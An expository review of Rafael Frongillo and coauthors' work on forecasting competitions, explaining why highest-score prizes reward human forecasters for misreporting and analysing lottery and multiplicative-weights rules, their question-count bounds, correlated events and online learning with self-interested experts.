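# Forecasting competitions with strategic forecasters: the work of Rafael Frongillo and coauthors

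## Why giving the prize to the highest score rewards dishonest forecasts

In a forecasting competition, entrants report probabilities for future events, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known and reward whoever did best. Most organisers use the highest-score rule, which the research papers call Simple Max, and give the prize to the entrant with the largest total score. Under this rule, an entrant can often improve her chances of winning by reporting a probability she does not believe. According to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), the rule remains the most popular partly because of a folk belief that having a large number of questions removes this problem.

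Rafael Frongillo is a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder. His research lies between theoretical machine learning and economics, according to CU Boulder's page *Rafael Frongillo*. Much of it concerns information elicitation, the design of incentives that lead self-interested people to give accurate and truthful information. He and several coauthors have studied when a single prize tempts forecasters to misreport, which methods of choosing a winner remove that temptation, and how many questions each method needs to find a good forecaster. The central paper is *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, by Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021).

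An organiser could avoid the problem by paying every entrant in proportion to her score, but few do. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give two reasons in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. The first is that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments. They doubt that Netflix's contest to predict film ratings would have caused such a stir without its million-dollar prize. The second is that a single payment is cheaper and legally simpler to make.

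### The quadratic score

Take a yes/no question, and write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. A forecaster who reports the probability r earns the quadratic score

S(r, y) = 1 − (y − r)²

which lies between 0 and 1, with higher being better. It is one minus the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who introduced it in 1950. A report of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it does not.

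Now suppose that she believes the probability is p. The score she expects from reporting r is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on r, and it is zero exactly when r = p. Any other report lowers her expected score by the square of its distance from her belief. A score whose expected value is highest at the honest report is called a proper scoring rule, and there are infinitely many of them. Shading a forecast by 0.1 lowers her expected score by only 0.01, so the incentive to be honest is weak near her true belief, and a modest reward for lying can outweigh it.

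### What changes when only first place pays

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting honestly. But an entrant who wins a prize only if she has the highest total wants the best chance of finishing first, and she may improve that chance with a dishonest report that lowers her expected score but makes her score more variable.

Frongillo and his coauthors illustrate this with three forecasters and one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice believes the probability is 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. The first three rows below show the results if they all report honestly, and the last row shows the result if only Alice changes her report, to 1.

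| Entrant | Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Charlie | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Alice, after switching | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Alice's forecast is exactly right, but she cannot win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. Reporting 1 instead lowers her expected score by a third but raises her chance of the prize from zero to one half. Reporting 0 works equally well. (The paper states that only 0 or 1 will do, but any report above 0.9 or below 0.1 is enough.) If Alice reports 0.95, Bob can no longer win with an honest 0.9, so he has an incentive to report 0.97, say.

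Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two entrants, who believe an event has probability 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has probability 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has probability 0.8. Reporting 0.91 lowers her expected score by about 0.012 but quadruples her chance of winning the prize.

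Alice is extremizing, which means reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than she believes. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed this in 2007, in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. They considered two forecasters predicting one event, each of whom cares about both her payment under a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. A forecaster who cares about beating her rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, even when rank is only part of what she wants. They worked out her best response to an honest rival, and also the equilibrium when the rival cares about rank too.

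As a result, good forecasters can look overconfident. If they believe 85% but report 95%, the events they rate at 95% will happen less than 95% of the time, even though their beliefs are well calibrated. Lichtendahl and Winkler also showed that a decision maker can stay well calibrated if she adjusts appropriately for the forecasters' exaggeration. This is a demanding condition, because she has to know at least roughly how competitive they are.

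Exaggeration may not always hurt the organiser. Lichtendahl and coauthors found in 2013 that, in one standard model of what forecasters know, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues cite this result and respond that better ways of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest reports. Their answer seems right for an organiser who wants a combined forecast. For an organiser who wants to know which entrant is best, the accuracy of the average doesn't matter, and the main concern is Alice's case.

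Forecasters may also distort their reports in the opposite direction by hedging, which means reporting a more moderate probability than they believe in order to protect a lead. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) admits to hedging in the first football prediction tournament at the University of York's mathematics department. He was ahead with a few games to go and switched to much more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. He notes that entrants in second or third place have the reverse motive. His remedy is to collect all forecasts before the first match, so that nobody knows the standings. This stops entrants from adjusting their forecasts to the standings, but it doesn't remove every reason to lie, since Alice has one without ever seeing the standings.

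Replacing the quadratic score with a different proper score does not help either. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no rule that picks the winner without randomness can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Hold the rivals' reports fixed. With m questions there are 2^m possible patterns of outcomes, and an entrant's report only determines which of those patterns make her the winner. There are finitely many sets of winning patterns but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must win under exactly the same patterns. An entrant who believes one of these reports loses nothing by sending another. This is why their own rule, ELF, uses lotteries. The theorem only concerns strict preference, so a rule without randomness may still bring entrants close to honesty.

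### The Kaggle winner of 2017

The standard real-life example is Kaggle's March Machine Learning Mania, an annual contest to predict the American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won it in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. Kaggle interviewed him afterwards, and the blog post *Wisdom of Week 20* (2017) quotes the interview at length.

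Landgraf built one model of the games and another, trained on the 2015 entries, of what his competitors were likely to submit. He then simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times. Because the top five places paid, he looked for the submission that finished in the top five most often. Each contestant could enter two sets of probabilities, so his candidates were pairs of sets drawn at random from the range that was plausible under his game model. He estimated that submitting his model's average forecast would have given him a 15% chance of a top-five finish, compared with 25% for the optimised pair.

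Frongillo and colleagues describe this as Landgraf's admission that he skewed his predictions. That is fair, since he submitted numbers he did not believe, although he presented this as a method and not as a confession. The 25% is for two entries and the 15% apparently for one, so some of the gain may come from the second entry. The interview passages show that he chose his final numbers to win, but not whether they were more extreme than his beliefs. The case is therefore good evidence that capable entrants strategise, but weaker evidence for extremizing in particular.

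*How (Not) to Run a Forecasting Competition*, a 2022 talk by Frongillo and the same coauthors, lists two harms from strategic reporting: the organiser may pick the wrong forecaster, and entrants waste effort. Landgraf's case also illustrates the second harm, which is unrelated to accuracy. He put effort into modelling other contestants that he could have put into forecasting basketball.

The 2017 contest almost certainly scored only 63 games, although Frongillo and colleagues count "the equivalent of just 2278 binary events". Their figure is the number of possible pairings among 68 teams (68 × 67 / 2). Entrants had to submit a probability for each pairing, but most pairings never take place in a knockout tournament. Glickman and Sonas, who helped run the 2014 contest, explain in *Introduction to the NCAA men's basketball prediction methods issue* (2015) that Kaggle scored only the 63 games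 among the last 64 teams that year. The tournament had the same format in 2017, and even with the play-in round, no more than 67 games could have been scored. The 2014 contest used a logarithmic score instead of the quadratic one, but both are proper, so the incentive problem is the same.

### How many questions an honest contest needs

To compare rules, Frongillo and colleagues use a simple model. There are n forecasters and m independent yes/no questions. Question t has a true probability θₜ that nobody knows. Forecaster i has a belief pᵢₜ about it, which stays fixed whatever she learns about the others, and she submits a report that may differ from it. She gets 1 if she wins and 0 if she does not, and cares about nothing else. Her accuracy is

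aᵢ = 1 − (1/m) Σₜ (pᵢₜ − θₜ)²

or one minus the mean squared distance between her beliefs and the truth. This definition uses beliefs, not reports, because the organiser wants the person who knows most. It also ignores luck, because the outcomes do not enter into it. In the example above Alice has an accuracy of 1, and Bob and Charlie have 0.84.

An honest forecaster's expected average score equals her accuracy minus the average of θₜ(1 − θₜ), which is the same for everyone. (With θ = 0.5 this average is 0.25, so accuracies of 1 and 0.84 give the scores of 0.75 and 0.59 in the table.) Ranking honest forecasters by expected score therefore ranks them by accuracy. Their actual scores can rank them differently only because of luck, which matters less when there are more questions.

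A forecaster is ε-optimal if her accuracy is within ε of the best entrant's. The event complexity of a rule is the smallest number of questions with which it picks an ε-optimal forecaster with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the beliefs and the true probabilities are. When entrants may lie, this guarantee requires some assumption about what they report. Frongillo and his coauthors make a weak one: no entrant sends a report if some other single report would do better whatever the rivals do.

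If everyone is honest, the highest-score rule needs at most

2 ln(n/δ) / ε²

questions. The proof is short. Let j be a forecaster who is not ε-optimal. Her expected total is more than mε below that of the best forecaster, so for her to win, either the best forecaster's total must fall at least mε/2 short of its expectation or j's must exceed hers by at least that much. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, limits the probability of each such accident to e^(−mε²/2). There are at most n accidents to guard against, and n·e^(−mε²/2) drops to δ when m reaches the number above.

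With 100 entrants, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 1,520 questions. Doubling the number of entrants adds only 139 questions, while halving ε quadruples the total. For 442 entrants, the reported figure for Kaggle in 2017, the formula gives about 1,820 questions, so 2,278 would be more than enough. With only 63 games, it guarantees that the winner is within about 0.54 of the best. That guarantee is useless in practice, since someone who answers 0.5 to every question is always within 0.25. Kaggle uses a different score, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

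Frongillo and colleagues proved that no rule could manage with far fewer questions, even if it knew the entrants' true beliefs. For small ε and δ = 1/8, every rule needs at least a constant times log(n)/ε² questions.

The reason is easiest to see with two forecasters, one of whom is certain that every event will happen and the other that none will. Let the true probabilities be either all 1/2 + ε or all 1/2 − ε. The two accuracies then differ by 2ε, so only one forecaster is acceptable, and picking her amounts to finding out which way a slightly biased coin leans. After m tosses the expected number of heads differs between the two coins by 2εm, while chance moves the count by about √m/2. The difference stands out only once m is of the order of 1/ε². (Forecasters who believed 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε would make a poor test. Their accuracies differ by only 4ε², and for small ε either would be an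 acceptable winner.)

The factor log n arises because there are many forecasters, any of whom might get lucky. To prove it, the authors turn the contest into a known problem in learning theory, choosing the best of n hypotheses from labelled data, with forecasters as the hypotheses and outcomes as the labels. That problem requires on the order of log(n)/ε² data points. The translation takes some work because a hypothesis's accuracy is defined over the whole population the data come from, while a forecaster's is defined over the particular questions asked.

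When entrants are honest, the highest-score rule is as good as any rule can be, up to a constant. The effect of strategic behaviour can be measured by how many more questions a rule needs when entrants may be dishonest.

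## Two rules that pick the winner partly by chance

Witkowski and colleagues designed the first rule that completely removes the reward for lying. Their rule, ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting), holds a lottery on every question and gives the winner one point. A better forecast gives an entrant a better chance of winning the lottery, and the entrant with the most points at the end wins the prize. (In the later version of their paper, they call this rule I-ELF and use ELF only for a contest with one lottery.) Frongillo and colleagues found that ELF needs a very large number of questions when there are many entrants. They proposed another rule, which adds up scores in the usual way and uses a weighted draw only to choose the winner at the end.

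### A lottery on every question

Once the outcome of a question is in, entrant i wins the point with probability

fᵢ = 1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − average score of the other entrants)

where n is the number of entrants and Sᵢ is her quadratic score on that question. Everyone starts with an equal chance of 1/n. An entrant's chance goes up if she scores better than her rivals do on average, and down if she scores worse. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, her chance can never fall below 0 or rise above 2/n.

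Under the highest-score rule, Alice could not win with her honest forecast of 0.5, but reporting 1 raised her chance to one half. Under ELF, her honest forecast scores 0.75 whatever happens, while Bob's and Charlie's scores average 0.59, so she gets the point with probability (1 + 0.75 − 0.59)/3 = 0.387. If she reports 1 instead, her score is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and her chance drops by more than a fifth, to (1 + 0.5 − 0.59)/3 = 0.303.

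An entrant's chance of winning the point rises linearly with her own score, and her report affects nothing else in the formula. She therefore maximizes her chance by maximizing her expected score, which means reporting honestly. This holds even if she thinks her rivals know more than she does, because she cannot change the average that the formula subtracts.

The subtraction matters because, as Witkowski and colleagues show, simply giving each entrant a chance of winning equal to her share of the total score brings back the incentive to lie. Suppose one of two entrants believes an event has probability 0.5 and expects her rival to report 1. If she reports honestly, she scores 0.75 either way. If the event happens, her rival scores 1 and her share is 3/7. If it does not, her rival scores 0 and she wins for certain. Her overall chance of winning is therefore 0.714. Reporting 0.8 raises it to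 0.745, because she still wins for certain if the event does not happen, and she gets a higher score if it does.

The prize depends on the total count of points, so honesty on each question must also give an entrant her best chance of winning overall. If she raises her chance of one point, her rivals' chances of it fall by the same total amount, split equally among them. This cannot hurt her in the final count, and it helps whenever that point decides the contest. The argument assumes she believes the answer to one question gives no information about the others. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) deals with linked questions. As a small exception, honesty may only tie for best if an entrant believes that she is perfectly right about some question and everyone else is perfectly wrong.

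### What the lotteries cost

ELF rewards skill only weakly. If one of n entrants scores 0.1 more per question than another, her chance of winning each point is only 0.1/(n − 1) higher. With 100 entrants, 1,520 questions would be enough for the highest-score rule if everyone were honest. Under ELF, a lead of 0.1 per question over that many questions adds about 1.5 points on average. An average entrant collects about 15 points, and luck typically moves her count up or down by about 4.

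To guarantee a winner within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, Witkowski and colleagues needed a number of questions that grows as n² ln(n)/ε². Frongillo and his coauthors lowered this to n ln(n)/ε² by changing one step of the proof. The original proof used Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how rarely an entrant wins a point and allows for as much luck as in a coin toss, with a variance of 1/4 per question. But someone who wins each point with probability at most 2/n has a variance of at most 2/n, or 0.02 with 100 entrants. Bernstein's inequality takes this variance into account, and it gives

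20(n − 1) ln(n/δ) / ε²

questions. (The theorem prints 5 in place of 20, with a slightly different logarithm, but the proof in the appendix yields 20.)

No further improvement can remove the factor n. Suppose one entrant is certain of the right answer to every question and the others are all certain of the wrong one. The highest-score rule would pick her after a single question. Under ELF she wins each point with probability 2/n, and each rival wins it with probability just under 1/n. With 100 entrants and 100 questions, she expects 2 points. Each rival expects about 1, but the luckiest of the 99 usually gets at least 4. Her doubled chance of winning each point is enough to beat the luckiest rival only once the average rival has on the order of ln n points, which takes about n ln n questions. Frongillo and colleagues proved that ELF needs more than (n/4) ln n questions when n is large.

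They also showed that a different lottery would not help. Their proof covers every rule that awards one point per question by an independent lottery and gives the prize to whoever has the most points, as long as the lottery makes honesty optimal, treats all entrants alike and never raises a rival's chance when an entrant improves her own. An earlier theorem about betting schemes implies that such a lottery must, like ELF's, give each entrant a chance of 1/n plus her score under some proper scoring rule, minus her rivals' average score under the same rule. Her chance can't fall below 0, so she can lose at most 1/n. She can also gain at most 1/n, so her chance can't exceed 2/n.

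For 100 entrants, the lower bound of (n/4) ln n is only 115 questions, while the upper bound with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 is about 1.5 million. The lower bound doesn't contain ε, and the authors leave open whether ELF really needs n ln(n)/ε² questions. They have settled how the required number of questions grows with the number of entrants, but a given contest could need well under 1.5 million.

### A single weighted draw

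The alternative rule comes from online learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm repeatedly decides which of several experts to follow. Let Fᵢ be entrant i's total quadratic score. The multiplicative weights rule, which a later paper calls Soft Max, draws one winner at random, with

P(i wins) = e^(ηFᵢ) / (e^(ηF₁) + … + e^(ηFₙ))

The organiser chooses η (eta), a positive number that determines how much the scores matter. With η = 0.01, an entrant who leads a rival by 100 points is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to win as that rival. An η close to zero gives all entrants nearly the same chance. If η is very large, the entrant with the highest total almost always wins, so the old incentives return.

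Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of algorithms called Follow the Regularized Leader (FTRL). These choose the winning probabilities π₁, …, πₙ that maximize

η Σ πᵢFᵢ − R(π)

The first term alone would put all the probability on the highest total, as the highest-score rule does. The regularizer R penalizes uneven probabilities, so the other entrants keep some chance of winning. Setting R(π) = Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ gives the formula above. Under the highest-score rule, a tiny change in a report can turn a certain loss into a win, and the penalty prevents such jumps. The proof fails for another common penalty, half the sum of squared probabilities, and Frongillo and his coauthors suspect that the penalty has to resemble the logarithmic one.

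### Why a small η brings honesty back

Fix everything except one entrant's report r on one question and its outcome y. Let w be her chance of winning if she scored 0 on this question. A score of S multiplies her weight in the draw by e^(ηS). Since S is at most 1, a small η makes e^(ηS) almost equal to 1 + ηS, and her chance of winning is roughly

w + ηw(1 − w) × S(r, y)

This is a straight line in her score, as in ELF. If w were the same for both outcomes, an honest report would be exactly optimal, because the score is proper. But w varies slightly, since the outcome changes her rivals' scores too. Write k₁ for the slope w(1 − w) if the event happens and k₀ for the slope if it does not. If she believes the probability is p, her best report is

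r = pk₁ / (pk₁ + (1 − p)k₀)

which equals p when the slopes are equal. One question changes anyone's total by at most 1, so the ratio k₁/k₀ lies between e^(−3η) and e^(3η), and r stays close to p.

A small incentive to misreport remains. Suppose η = 0.1 and an entrant who believes an event has probability 0.5 is far behind a leader who reports 1. She gains the most ground if the leader is wrong, so her best report is about 0.474.

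Frongillo and colleagues proved that, for any η below 1/4, every undominated report lies within 4η of the entrant's belief on every question. A report is undominated if no other single report does better whatever the rivals do. When an entrant makes her forecast, she doesn't know how the other questions will turn out. But however they turn out, her best report lies within 4η of her belief, and her chance of winning falls steadily as her report moves further from that best one. She can therefore always improve a report outside this range by moving it to the nearest edge.

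The limit of 4η is larger than necessary, because slopes that differ by a factor of e^(3η) can move the report by at most 3η/4 in the formula for r.

Many results on approximate truthfulness guarantee only that an entrant gains little by lying. This is much weaker than a limit on the distance between reports and beliefs, and an organiser can achieve it trivially. Suppose she uses the highest-score rule with probability 1% and otherwise picks the winner uniformly at random. In the three-person example, Alice wins with probability 0.33 if she honestly reports 0.5 and 0.335 if she reports 1. Reporting 1 is still slightly better for her, so the organiser still receives a useless forecast. A limit on the distance between reports and beliefs rules this out. It also lets the organiser learn about beliefs from scores, which she can calculate only from reports.

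### How many questions the draw needs

To prove that the rule finds a good forecaster, Frongillo and his coauthors set η = ε/40 and compare the best entrant with one whose accuracy is more than ε worse. Three things could hide this difference in accuracy.

With this η, every report lies within ε/10 of the entrant's belief. The quadratic score changes at most twice as fast as the report, so misreporting changes an entrant's expected average score by at most ε/5. By Hoeffding's inequality, 12.5 ln(2n/δ)/ε² questions are enough to keep the effect of luck in the outcomes below ε/5 for every relevant entrant, except with probability δ/2. Each of these errors can affect both entrants, so together they account for at most four fifths of the gap, and the worse entrant still trails by at least ε/5 per question.

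The remaining risk is that the draw picks her anyway. After m questions her weight is at most e^(−ηmε/5) times the leader's. The chance that any such entrant wins is below δ/2 once m reaches 5 ln(2n/δ)/(ηε), which for η = ε/40 is

200 ln(2n/δ) / ε²

This is 16 times the number needed to control luck in the outcomes, so most of the questions serve to offset the randomness that the organiser added.

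Frongillo and colleagues also analysed a rule that adds random noise to each entrant's total and gives the prize to the highest result. With noise from the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, reports again stay close to beliefs, and 392 ln(2n/δ)/ε² questions are enough. For ε = 0.1, the average size of the noise is 560 points. Their proof does not work for normally distributed noise, because its tails fall off so quickly that an entrant's incentive to gamble would keep growing the further they were from winning.

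The table compares the guarantees for 100 entrants, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The figures are calculated from the bounds.

| Rule | Bound | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, honest entrants | 2 ln(n/δ)/ε² | 1,520 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.0025 | 200 ln(2n/δ)/ε² | 166,000 |
| ELF, newer bound | 20(n − 1) ln(n/δ)/ε² | 1.5 million |
| ELF, earlier bound | 2(n − 1)² ln(4(n − 1)/δ)/ε² | 17.6 million |

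(The earlier bound is as Frongillo and colleagues quote it. The later version of Witkowski and colleagues' paper has a slightly smaller logarithm, which gives 16.2 million.)

Frongillo and his coauthors conclude that strategic behaviour increases the number of questions needed by at most a constant factor, because the number grows as ln(n)/ε² for both the honest benchmark and multiplicative weights. That is correct, but the constant is about 109 in this example. Multiplicative weights also needs many entrants to have an advantage over ELF. With δ = 0.05 and a dozen entrants or fewer, ELF has the better guarantee, and its entrants have no reason to lie.

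### Would it work in a real contest?

Frongillo and colleagues give the size of the 2017 Kaggle contest as 442 entrants and 2,278 questions. If one entrant in a contest of that size beat every rival by 0.1 per question, she would lead by 228 points. With η = 0.0025, her weight would be only 1.77 times that of each rival, and she would win with probability 0.4%, compared with 0.23% in an even draw. ELF would not help her much either. Under ELF, she would expect 5.7 points and each rival about 5.2, but the luckiest rival would usually have at least 12. With the 63 games that Kaggle probably scored, the weighted draw would be almost exactly even.

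However, the bounds give sufficient numbers of questions, and fewer may be enough. With the limit of 3η/4 in place of 4η, the same proof works with η = ε/7.5 and about 31,000 questions instead of 166,000. An organiser could also choose a larger η than the theorem recommends. With η = 0.04, an entrant who leads by 0.1 per question wins 95% of the time, and undominated reports still lie within 0.03 of beliefs, whereas the published limit of 4η guarantees only 0.16. But 0.1 per question is a huge lead, given that someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.75. With a lead of 0.01, she would win only 0.6% of the time.

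In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain that both rules work by adding so much noise that an entrant gains little by making her own score more variable. They know of no meaningful competition that has used either rule.

A larger η also gives entrants more reason to strategise. Frongillo and colleagues point out that entrants may still waste effort on modelling their rivals, as Landgraf did, even when their reports are close to the truth. A smaller η reduces the gain from strategising, but halving η doubles the number of questions the guarantee requires. Frongillo and colleagues do not know how small η must be before entrants stop strategising.

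An exactly truthful rule would solve this problem, but they leave open whether such a rule can find a good forecaster with only about ln(n)/ε² questions. Their lower bound shows that ELF and similar lotteries can't, but it doesn't cover every possible rule. They suggest looking for a rule under which an entrant's chance of winning is a concave function of all her reports taken together. Such a rule would have an equilibrium, and a standard construction could turn it into a rule under which honesty is an equilibrium. So far they have shown concavity only for one report at a time.

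Later work on a related problem, choosing an expert in each round, gives some reason for doubt. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) built an exactly truthful rule from ELF in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*. Their bound on its shortfall against the best expert grows with the square root of the number of experts. They suspect, but have not proved, that no exactly truthful rule can avoid this.

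## Linked questions and experts chosen round by round

The guarantees for ELF and the multiplicative weights rule hold only if the questions are independent, and real questions often aren't. Swing states, for example, tend to vote the same way, and an early upset in a knockout tournament changes the odds of later games. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, which Frongillo wrote with Manuel Lladser, Anish Thilagar and Bo Waggoner, extends the guarantee for multiplicative weights to questions with limited links between them. The 2021 paper had already applied the same rule to a learner who follows one forecaster at a time and chooses again after every outcome.

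### When more questions do not help

If m questions always have the same answer, the organiser sees only one independent outcome, however large m is. She learns no more than she did from the contest between Alice, Bob and Charlie. If the questions instead come in separate groups of b identical ones, she has m/b independent questions, which is enough once m is large.

Links between questions can be just as harmful when the answers differ. Suppose a hidden coin toss sets a single probability, either 1/4 or 3/4, for all the events, which are then independent. Before the toss, each event has probability 1/2, so a perfect forecaster says 1/2 every time. Two rivals also give the same forecast every time, one 1/4 and the other 3/4.

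| Report on every question | Accuracy | Average score if the bias is 1/4 | Average score if the bias is 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/4 | 0.9375 | 0.8125 | 0.5625 |
| 3/4 | 0.9375 | 0.5625 | 0.8125 |

Whichever bias the coin selects, one rival beats the perfect forecaster by about 0.06 per question. After 1,600 questions that rival leads by about 100 points, give or take 9, and her lead grows with further questions.

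The amount of randomness in the outcomes does not explain which cases are hopeless. The hidden-bias questions are hopeless even though each has at least 0.81 bits of Shannon entropy. Pairs of identical fair coin tosses have only 0.5 bits per question, but they just double the number of questions needed.

The model treats the hidden toss as pure chance, so a rival who says 1/4 when the bias is 1/4 has only made a lucky guess. Its guarantee relies on the true probabilities already reflecting everything that anyone could have known. In a real contest, the rival may have known something about the bias and deserve to win, and the organiser can't easily tell inside knowledge from a lucky guess.

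### Block correlation

To separate the manageable cases from the hopeless ones, the 2023 paper defines (b, c)-block correlation. Each question t has a block Bₜ of at most b questions, including t itself, that may influence it in any way. All the other questions together may change its probability by less than c:

|P(Yₜ = 1) − P(Yₜ = 1 | all outcomes outside Bₜ)| < c

where Yₜ is the outcome of question t. The inequality must hold for every possible pattern of outcomes outside the block. Independent questions satisfy it with b = 1 and any positive c. The hidden-bias example has b = 1 and c = 1/4, and c can't be made much smaller unless b is close to m, because even a modest sample of outcomes reveals the bias.

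The paper's example is an election for local representatives across the United States. National issues and presidential candidates shift every race a little, and c limits this effect. A ballot measure or a statewide contest can change turnout much more, but only in its state. The races in each state therefore form a block, and b is the largest number of races in any state.

With such links, multiplicative weights picks an ε-optimal forecaster with probability at least 1 − δ after

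400 b² ln(8n/δ) / ε²

questions, if η = ε/(80b) and c is at most ε/20. For 100 entrants, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 387,000 questions when b = 1 and 1.5 million when b = 2.

A real election can't meet these requirements. California alone elects 52 members of the House of Representatives, and b = 52 requires about a billion questions, while the whole House has 435 seats. The condition on c is also very strict. With ε = 0.1, it allows learning every result outside a state to move the probability of a race in that state by at most half a percentage point, and a national swing can easily move it more. The theorem mainly shows that the dependence on the number of entrants remains logarithmic when links between questions are limited.

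### Why the guarantee survives limited links

When questions are linked, a change in one question's outcome may come with changes in the others in its block, so an entrant's total can move by b points instead of one. The outcomes outside the block can also shift her probability for that question by up to c. Every undominated report therefore lies within 4bη + c of her belief, compared with 4η for independent questions. With the theorem's parameter choices, this bound is ε/10, the same as before.

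The harder step is to show that total scores stay close to their expected values. The usual proof removes questions from the sum one at a time, starting with the last, and relies on the earlier outcomes barely changing the expected value of the one it removes. This fails if the last question depends strongly on an earlier one. The authors therefore remove the influencing questions along with it, and put in their place fresh copies drawn using only the outcomes that do not influence the last question. What remains has the same distribution as the original questions, so they can repeat the step. They show that all these replacements change the total only slightly.

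(The paper's proof contains a slip when it passes from outcomes to scores. It treats a sum of weighted deviations as no larger than the unweighted sum, which can fail when the weights have different signs. Applying the same bound directly to the scores fixes the problem.)

The result has a factor of b² because each removal can involve b questions. This factor may be too pessimistic. If the m questions form separate groups of b identical questions, chance moves the total by about √(bm), while the paper's bound allows for b√m. The authors don't know whether they can close this gap. If they could, the number of questions needed would grow with b instead of b², as the example's m/b independent questions suggest.

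The theorem also requires every entrant to believe in links of the same limited kind. The authors do not know what happens if one badly misinformed entrant thinks all the questions will resolve the same way. There is also no practical rule that makes honesty exactly optimal when questions are linked. An organiser could ask for the probability of every combination of outcomes and hold a single lottery, but with 20 questions each entrant would have to supply over a million probabilities.

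### Experts who want to be followed

In online learning, questions arrive one at a time over T rounds. In each round, each of n experts reports a probability, a learner adopts one expert's forecast, and then the outcome becomes known. The learner chooses the expert at random, giving more weight to those who have done well so far. Her regret is the best single expert's total score minus her own. A rule for choosing experts is no-regret if regret divided by T shrinks towards zero as T grows.

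In the standard theory, experts are honest. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, instead assumed that each expert wants as much credibility as possible, measured by the weight the learner gives her. The quadratic score keeps such experts honest if the learner multiplies each weight by 1 − η × (1 − score), because an expert's new weight then rises linearly with her score. Absolute loss, the distance between report and outcome, is harder to handle because an expert who believes the probability is 0.6 minimizes her expected loss by reporting 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that no algorithm can make regret vanish under this loss. According to Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, the proof covers algorithms that keep weights on the experts and update them under mild restrictions.

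Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, objected that reputation is relative. Doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence, so an expert should care about her share of the total weight, which is her chance of being followed. But then even the quadratic score doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose one of ten experts believes an event has probability 0.5 and the others all report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so each point she scores adds more to her share. Her best report is therefore higher than 0.5, at about 0.52 when η = 0.1.

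Their solution borrows from betting. Each expert stakes a fraction η of her current chance πᵢ, and her new chance is

πᵢ × [1 + η(Sᵢ − S̄)]

where Sᵢ is her score and S̄ is the average score of all the experts, weighted by their chances. The new chances add up to one automatically, so the learner never has to rescale them, and rescaling was what distorted the incentives. Regret is at most 2√(T ln n), which is of the same order as the best possible for honest experts under general losses.

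The rule is exactly truthful only for experts who care about nothing beyond the next round. An expert's expected gain in any round is proportional to πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), so the outcome of one round affects how much she can gain in the next. In an example with two experts, Freeman and colleagues show that an expert whose belief is 0.7 can do very slightly better two rounds later by reporting 0.699, if η is large enough.

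They also proposed running a version of ELF in every round, with fresh lotteries for all past questions, but could not prove that its regret vanishes. Under this version, experts who look ahead have no reason to lie. The original ELF fails. If two experts only ever report 0 or 1, whoever is right is certain to win the point when they disagree. The learner therefore follows the current leader, and an unlucky sequence can make the leader wrong again and again. The new version gives the right expert only a 75% chance of the point. On forecasts of 267 American football games, its regret seemed to shrink over time, but it did worse than their betting rule, especially with many experts.

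### Near-honesty over many rounds

Frongillo and colleagues gave the first no-regret guarantee for experts who look beyond the next round. In each round, an expert may attach any non-negative weights to her chances of being followed in later rounds, as long as at least one weight is positive. She may care only about the next round, only about a prize after the last round, or about every round equally, and she may change her priorities between rounds.

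They measure the learner against what the experts believe, because dishonest reports would make a poor yardstick. If expert i believes pᵢₜ in round t, reports rᵢₜ and is followed with probability πᵢₜ, belief regret is

maxᵢ Σₜ S(pᵢₜ, yₜ) − Σₜ Σᵢ πᵢₜ S(rᵢₜ, yₜ)

The learner uses multiplicative weights in every round. As in the one-off contest, an expert who moves a report further than 4η from her belief lowers her chance of being followed in each later round, and so lowers any weighted sum of those chances. This is true however much she values being followed in each round, so the learner doesn't need to know her priorities.

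Two quantities make up the bound. FTRL's ordinary guarantee, which compares the learner with the experts' reports, allows a shortfall of 2ηT + ln(n)/η. Misreporting by up to 4η changes the best expert's score by at most 8η per round, which adds 8ηT. Setting η = √(ln(n)/(10T)) balances the terms, and belief regret is at most

2√(10 T ln n)

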